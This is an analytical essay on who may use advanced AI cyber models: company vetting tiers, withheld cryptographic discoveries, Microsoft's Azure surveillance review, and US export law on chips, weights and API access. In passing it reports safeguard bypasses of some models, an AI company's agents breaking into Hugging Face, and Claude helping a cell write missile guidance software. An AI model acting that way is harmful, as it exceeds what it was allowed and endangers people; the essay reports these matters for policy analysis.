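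This arrangement lets Anthropic sell one expensive model to two groups of customers. A rival who gets past either Fable's safeguards or the vetting for Mythos can therefore use the same capabilities.

### Who qualifies, and who decides?

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with three tiers that organisations can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier. OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

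| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing attack tools | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations |
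| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised attacks and research into flaws | Organisations, with some exceptions |

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different principles. In April, when Anthropic was choosing its partners, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By October Anthropic had moved much closer to this approach. OpenAI limits its most sensitive models to a smaller group, and even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

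Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or a similar credential. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. These are sensible tests of competence, but a patient intelligence service could set up a real testing firm that passes them.

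An adversary could also break into a customer that has already passed the provider's checks. VKTR referred to a report that an unauthorised group had reached Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. The evidence is weak because it is only a headline, but the risk grows with each customer that gains access. Anthropic therefore limits the highest tier to 25 users per organisation, and requires background checks and phishing-resistant logins for both upper tiers. It relies on customers to attest that they have many of these protections.

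Governments can apply to both companies. Anthropic has specific requirements for government red teams, the staff who attack their own side's systems to test them. Applicants must name the team's leader, confirm that someone responsible for each system approves the test in advance, and show certificates or past work. The requirements do not limit applicants to American governments, although Anthropic's location and ownership rules still apply.

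OpenAI demonstrated its April model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 security specialists from the US federal government and briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), government applicants went through the same vetting as businesses. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including defence organisations and police forces, now have access to Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

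The companies make most decisions about access themselves, and outsiders can't easily check them. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI gave a small group full use of Astra's cyber abilities in September, it said the group included the US government but declined to name the other organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Anthropic's highest tier. A foreign agency that wants to test its own power grid with the least restricted version of Mythos must therefore expect the US government to learn about it and perhaps object.

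### Withholding a discovery

The strongest control a company has is to withhold its models from customers entirely. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't repair them as it would an ordinary bug. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers use different mathematics and are not affected.

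The companies promptly told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that nobody can use the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates might have helped a rival estimate how capable a model must be to repeat the work.

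In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published the details of similar research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details let other researchers learn from them without putting anyone at risk.

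Withholding a discovery from everyone avoids the problem of recognising disguised customers, but it works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had already made it independently, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Announcing the discovery also alerts every capable rival that there is something to find. The companies accepted this because defenders need time to replace the old cryptography. They expect to finish moving their own systems off it in the first half of 2027.

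The secrecy also harms defenders, who have to replace their systems without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting messages from officials and technology companies left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

Telling one government first also gives that government an advantage. American agencies could use the time to protect their own networks and, in principle, to read other countries' messages. The companies did not say whether they had asked for any limits on this. Foreign governments that still rely on the older cryptography have to trust that the United States will use the information only to fix vulnerable systems.

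### What Microsoft could not see

Companies can act on misuse only if they learn of it. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, which had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The three outlets found that the army was collecting and analysing millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026). Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

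Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products by interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm. It found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. But Microsoft (2025) admitted that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on clouds run by other companies.

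After the article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, contract-related documents and emails, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), thanked The Guardian and explained that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

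Microsoft did not see the surveillance partly because it refuses to open customers' content in this type of investigation. It has good reason to refuse, since few hospitals or foreign ministries would store their files with a company that might read them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the records Microsoft was willing to examine also contained signs of the surveillance, which the first review had not recognised.

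The suspension came 50 days after the article, too late to stop the unit from keeping its data. GeekWire cites The Guardian's report that the unit had moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions. A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the suspension was not harming operations. The source had an obvious reason to say so, but the early transfer makes the claim believable.

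Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company commits to stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and to a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures are more promising than trying to inspect a military customer's files, because they rely on information Microsoft can get.

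However, employees who hold foreign security clearances may have to keep secrets from the company, so Microsoft is reviewing how it manages them. The Decoder (2026) notes that the summary leaves out the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel, which local media linked to ethics violations. It also cites a Guardian report that investigators examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military.

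An AI company that keeps its customers' prompts can see much more than Microsoft could. But an army can prevent this by negotiating an exemption from data retention or running its own copy of the model. The provider then has to rely on business records, employees and journalists, as Microsoft did.

### Who profits from access?

A company that decides who may use its most dangerous models also charges the customers it admits. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe.

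Some of these incentives favour careful vetting. A disaster traced to a badly vetted customer would damage the company's reputation and its share sale. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it tells customers that a purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic offered its first partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. This helped them repair software, but it also gave them time to build their work around a product Anthropic planned to charge for later.

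Still, the company keeps everything paid by a customer it has doubts about, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Anthropic has also cut the price of a million output tokens from $125 for Mythos Preview to $40 for Mythos 5.2, so it has to sell more of them to keep its revenue up.

Decisions about access also affect competition among customers. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller rival without Mythos might have found fewer flaws and lost clients to these companies. In June OpenAI began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5, with its looser safeguards, into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Vendors that OpenAI turns down have to compete with those products.

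Refusing a customer can also send the business to a competitor. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its two limits, other suppliers took over the work, and the Israeli unit reportedly looked to Amazon. Customers that Anthropic refuses for Mythos may soon have alternatives too, since in June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

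## What does export law cover?

Export law binds every American supplier, unlike a single company's own rules. The United States has applied it mainly to AI chips. In January 2025 the government added a category for the weights of some closed models, but no company ever had to comply with it. In June 2026 the government went further and restricted who could send prompts to two Anthropic models.

### Control by item, end use and recipient

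The main American law on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a licence because of what an item is, how it will be used or who will receive it.

Item-based controls use a list in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item's entry and destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

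End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item and can apply even if the item is not on the list. For example, Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military intelligence work in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries.

Some export controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS names some buyers individually on its Entity List, and Americans generally need a licence to supply them. BIS covers others as a class, such as companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

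An American firm that sells Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs an export licence to ship them to Shanghai, because of the item and the destination. It also needs one to ship them to Alibaba's office in Germany, because of the recipient. It may now need one to ship them to a German data centre that will rent them to Alibaba, because of the end use.

When an export requires a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve or refuse each application, and it can become stricter or more lenient without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews applications for advanced chips.

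BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before issuing public restrictions.

Export law covers some transfers made inside the United States. Under the deemed export rule, an American company that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in California has exported it to China, unless the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident.

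| | By item | By end use | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Listed | Data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies, since November 2026 | Companies with a Chinese ultimate parent |
| Closed weights | Listed in January 2025, removed in November 2026 | General rules, such as the one on military intelligence | General rules, such as the Entity List |
| Published weights | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations |
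| API access | Never listed | Two Anthropic models, in June 2026 | All foreign persons, for the same two models |

### Advanced chips

BIS has expanded its controls on advanced chips "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been buying Blackwell chips abroad without licences before then, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

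The doubt may have arisen because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a large Biden-era rule on AI exports. Morrison Foerster notes that parts of that rule repeated older guidance, and companies could no longer be sure which parts still applied.

Chips also reach China illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. Part of their evidence comes from customs records, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the first country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

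The gap alone is weak evidence, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that China may import freely. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. But the prices don't show whether the sellers had licences, and SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the estimate, sells data on the chip trade.

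### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could lawfully rent the same chip in a foreign data centre. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed that conclusion in 2014. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) calls this a loophole and describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of renting American AI chips to Chinese customers.

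The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap by attaching a condition to exported chips, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

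Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to an owner that had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer?

The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary therefore counts as a Chinese customer.

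The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership or control, so checking where a customer is registered isn't enough. This requirement resembles Anthropic's ownership rule, except that BIS looks for the ultimate parent, which may be hard to identify in a joint venture.

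The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, so Alibaba cannot avoid it by renting through an independent reseller. The data centre still has to know, or find out, who the reseller's customers are.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The rule applies only above a threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip calculates and how precise the numbers are that it calculates with:

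TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. The regulations exclude the faster speed that makers often advertise, which depends on skipping zeros in the data.

Nvidia lists the H100, a chip from 2022, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold of 12,000,000. The newer Blackwell B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000. About 333 B200s reach the threshold, and they would fill 42 servers at eight chips each.

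This is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that developers use to train a leading model. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, a realistic rate, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order on AI. A company that stays below 12,000,000 TPP can fine-tune a model or run a modest service, but it cannot train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

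The government previously allowed more computing power. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception in the January 2025 rule for shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100 chips, an amount BIS then considered too small to be a significant risk. The comparison is loose because the exception counted chips shipped in a year and was not open to Chinese companies, whereas the new threshold counts the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

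A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting 300 chips in each of a hundred places. But BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This should stop companies from splitting a training run among several sites, since the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. It is less likely to stop a company that only wants to answer customers' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model independently.

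### Ninety days to get a licence

Data centres that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, and that a data centre that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Such an operator could lose access to the next generation of chips, though it would keep the ones it already owns.

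Some suppliers acted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. Threatening future supplies seems to work well against companies that have to keep buying chips.

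Another part of the rule explains why the manufacturers acted so broadly. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

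The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. This matters to companies such as ByteDance, which needs a great deal of computing power to run TikTok. BIS argues that recommender systems do not pose the same threat. But a customer can use the same chips to train a language model, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the data centre knows what its customer is doing.

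The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule itself, something a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan had never seen before. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

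### Does the November rule cover API access?

The rule controls chips and computing power. BIS's summary doesn't mention API access to a finished model. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but doesn't overturn it. A Chinese company that buys answers from GPT or Gemini is not renting chips in the ordinary sense.

The wording still leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers selling a model's answers. It covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company, and a provider that answers a customer's prompts is using computing power on that customer's behalf. If Microsoft kept 400 B200 chips in Singapore fully occupied with ByteDance's prompts, the rule, read literally, might apply, since BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. But the stated target is Chinese companies that use American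 chips "to train advanced SI models", and a company that buys answers does not choose which program the chips run.

Even on the broader reading, the provider could answer the prompts from Texas, because the rule applies only to chips that have left the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

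### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The United States once had an export-control category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created this category, ECCN 4E091, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A developer would have needed a licence to store such weights in many foreign data centres, even ones it owned.

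The rule took effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced the rule, but the category remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed it.

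A company that sends a file of model weights abroad is still transferring technology, and it would need a licence to send that file to a military intelligence service in China. But no entry on the control list now requires a licence just because the file contains a frontier model. When an American company installs its best model in Abu Dhabi, it relies mainly on its own contracts and security to keep the weights there.

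### Published models

Export law doesn't apply to published software. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes material that its owner has made public, and ECCN 4E091 covered only closed models. Amazon therefore needed no licence to publish the weights of Ergo, even though anyone in the Chinese army could download them the same day.

The exclusion has a good reason behind it, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. However, if the government controlled closed weights again, a developer would need a licence to give a model to one foreign company but not to give it to everybody. A developer could avoid the licence by publishing the model, which would be worse for security than the sale the government was trying to control.

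### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. This requirement covered people living in the United States without permanent residence, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

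The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone. A provider can tell where a request comes from, but an ordinary customer's account does not record citizenship, and a business account may have hundreds of users. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off American companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

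The government did not publish its reasons. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the order to an American company's warning to senior officials. The company said researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use it to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get these capabilities.

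Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Outsiders could not judge this without seeing the method. Britain's AISI had also made some progress towards a general way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so the concern had some basis. But if other models had the same weakness, attackers could use those models despite an order against one company.

Some observers suspected another motive for the letter, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security reported the speculation without endorsing it, and argued that Commerce could end it by explaining the threat publicly. The suspicion was hard to answer because Commerce kept details of the threat secret and issued the letter without a review by the other agencies that usually help set export controls. Such a review could have shown in advance that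 Anthropic would have to cut off Americans as well.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so the version with more safeguards stayed unavailable for longer. This makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the models, since Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos and sold Fable to the public.

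The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the second letter, another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer had shown officials the models before release and called the limit a short-term step. This is some evidence against the theory that the government was singling out Anthropic. It also shows that officials could get much the same result by asking, without needing to find a legal basis.

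### Is answering a prompt an export?

The legal basis for the Anthropic order was doubtful. Lutnick's letter treated access to the models as an export in two ways. Anthropic would export a model by "sending or taking" it out of the United States, and it would make a deemed export by releasing it to a foreigner inside the country. Both require something controlled to pass from Anthropic to the user.

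When a Fable user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user never sees them or the program that runs them. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

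BIS's treatment of cloud services also favours Anthropic. Mayer Brown lists BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry has relied on ever since. They allow a company to let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Fable's customers seem to meet those conditions. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks it now.

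The comparison with cloud services is imperfect because Mythos can give customers a working attack they could not write themselves, whereas someone who rents a server usually has to know how to do the work. The security reasons for controlling exports therefore apply much more strongly to Mythos than to a rented server. This is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that existing law covers access to a model.

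With ordinary software, programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people can hardly read. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code. It would be strange for the law to treat a Fable user more strictly than someone who receives object code, since the Fable user gets only some of Fable's answers and not the program itself.

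### The distillation argument

The government's best reply is that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a model with similar abilities, a process called distillation. Anthropic has made this point in its complaints about Chinese developers. If distillation transfers much of what makes a model valuable, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to a slow release of the technology.

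Harvard Law Review counters that the possibility of distillation should not be enough to make a release, and it draws a comparison with object code. Working backwards from object code to something like the source code is difficult and inefficient, but a skilled engineer can do it, and the regulations still don't treat object code as a deemed export.

The response is good but not conclusive. If Anthropic's accusations are right, rivals already use distillation every day, and a court might treat that differently from a theoretical risk.

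The distillation argument also justifies a much narrower order than the one the government issued. Limiting the volume of requests or banning customers tied to rival developers would address distillation, but the June order covered even a Canadian lawyer asking a single question. Anthropic had not seen any attempt to distil Mythos 5, and the order was reportedly prompted by a way to bypass the safeguards, which is a separate problem.

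Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the government could instead focus on individual answers, some of which might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Anthropic clearly releases its answers to the user, so this approach would avoid the dispute about "release". For example, when Claude helped the cell in Yemen write guidance software for missiles, its answers could have been controlled whether or not the model was.

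But the theory would cover only answers on particular subjects, and most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they help to develop. Complying would also be difficult, because a provider would have to recognise a controlled answer before sending it. Anthropic already uses classifiers for a similar task with cyberattacks and biology, and they produce many false alarms.

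### Did the cited provisions fit?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis. But the section covers countries such as China and Russia, while the order applied to people from every country. The government could argue that a Chinese agent might use a Canadian's account, but that reasoning would remove the section's geographical limits.

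The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on exporting emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model is a fair example of such a technology, but the government still has to show that answering a prompt is an export.

The letter was also unusual in treating the model itself as the controlled item, since ECCN 4E091 had covered only the weights. Even if BIS had enforced that category, it would have helped the government little in June, because customers who use a model through an API don't receive the weights.

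Anthropic could have argued that the exclusion for published software covered Fable 5, since anyone could buy access to it. This defence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic sold the model's answers without publishing the model itself. But the government would have had difficulty making that objection, because if using Fable does not give people the model, Anthropic has not exported it either. The exclusion could not have helped with Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

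### Sanctions as an alternative

The government might have had more success with sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict a wide range of dealings with foreigners, so the Treasury doesn't have to show that a service is an export. The Treasury already uses the act to ban some cloud services to Russia.

But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from this power, to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. A model's answers are mostly text, so the exclusion arguably covers them. According to the Harvard Law Review, an earlier emergency order on information technology would not help much, because it deals with technology coming into the United States and is meant for countries the government has identified as adversaries.

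Congress gave Commerce and the Treasury each part of the authority the June order needed. Commerce can send an is-informed letter to a single company without notice, but its power covers exports rather than services. The Treasury's power covers services, but it has no direct equivalent of that letter.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

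The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion the access it had sued for. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to stop, unless the same dispute is likely to arise again. Legion could argue that this dispute is likely to recur, since the government never conceded that the order was unlawful and could send another letter on the next release. But the withdrawal may keep a court from deciding whether answering a prompt is an export.

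When BIS rewrote its rules on remote access in November, it regulated the chips but did not settle whether access to a model is an export. AI companies are left with three advisory opinions that suggest they can serve foreigners freely and one letter written on the assumption that they could not.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS would publish technical limits under 0Y521, its temporary category for technologies it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence. The limits would at least treat competitors alike, though BIS would still need a good legal reason to count API access as an export.

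### Wassenaar and the European Union

American controls do not bind a French or Chinese developer that serves its own model on its own computers. Governments try to avoid such gaps by agreeing on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement, which does not include China, is not a treaty, and each member government decides under its own law whether to grant a licence.

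The European Union applies the Wassenaar list, together with lists from other international groups, through Regulation 2021/821. A company needs a licence from its national authorities to export any listed item from the EU. Exports include sending software outside the EU electronically and making it available for people there to download. A European developer would therefore need a licence to email a controlled program to Shanghai, just as it would to post a disk.

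Like American law, the regulation also covers some unlisted items because of their use. National authorities can tell an exporter that it needs a licence if an item may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. "Military end use" mostly covers parts for weapons and equipment for making them, so a foreign military headquarters' use of a chatbot to summarise reports would probably fall outside it. A separate rule covers surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

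The EU and Wassenaar exemption for generally available software lets European developers publish open-weight models as freely as American developers can. It also covers software sold to the general public, but only if users can install it themselves. A model behind an API doesn't qualify, since customers never install it. European providers don't necessarily need a licence to answer a foreigner's prompt, however. The EU's rules control transfers of software and technology, so they raise the same question as the June order did in the United States.

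Wassenaar's members are unlikely to agree soon on whether to control AI models. The arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any new entry for them. Several Western governments and Japan have dealt with this problem for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment by adopting similar controls outside the arrangement, each under its own national law.

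## Which further controls have been proposed?

Export law covers chips much better than it covers a model's answers, and American lawmakers and officials have proposed new controls to fill the gap. Some resemble earlier attempts to keep commercial technology from rival armies while American companies kept selling it abroad.

### Encryption, satellite images and computers

For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export encryption software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. An eavesdropper had to try at most about 1.1 trillion keys to break a 40-bit code. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use had far too many possible values to search. Netscape made one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke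 a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

The limits lasted until January 2000, when the government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review. By then the limits were mainly hurting American companies, because foreign competitors sold strong products based on the same published mathematics. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export lawfully, and scanned it into a computer in Europe.

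The weak versions remained a security risk long after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The encryption controls failed because foreigners could write encryption software from public knowledge. CSIS asked whether limits on open-weight models would turn out like these controls or like limits on nuclear exports. A model that anyone can download is much closer to PGP, an encryption program, than to nuclear exports. A closed frontier model is harder to replace because a rival needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a large supply of chips to build one.

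A limit on satellite images lasted longer. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those foreign companies sold. Regulators set the limit at two metres, meaning each pixel covered a square of ground two metres across, and relaxed it to 0.4 metres in 2020. A car covers about two pixels at the old limit and about 50 at the new one. The old limit worked while every company that could sell sharper images needed an American licence. But the European company Airbus had been selling half-metre images for years before the change, so towards the end the rule mostly held back Airbus's American competitors.

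The Pentagon also tried buying exclusive access to commercial satellite images. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, it paid about $2 million a month for all the pictures of the area from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This was affordable because the Pentagon needed exclusive rights to only one region. An AI company's customers use the same model everywhere, so exclusive rights to it would cost far more.

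The government had to keep raising its limits on exported computers because ordinary business machines kept passing them. From January 1996, companies needed a licence to sell a civilian customer in China or Russia a computer faster than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. By March 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, about 27 times as high. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a faster one. BIS's November rule on renting chips guards against this by adding up the computing power of linked data centres, but its threshold will also go out of date unless the agency keeps revising it.

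### What Congress is considering

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI are before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

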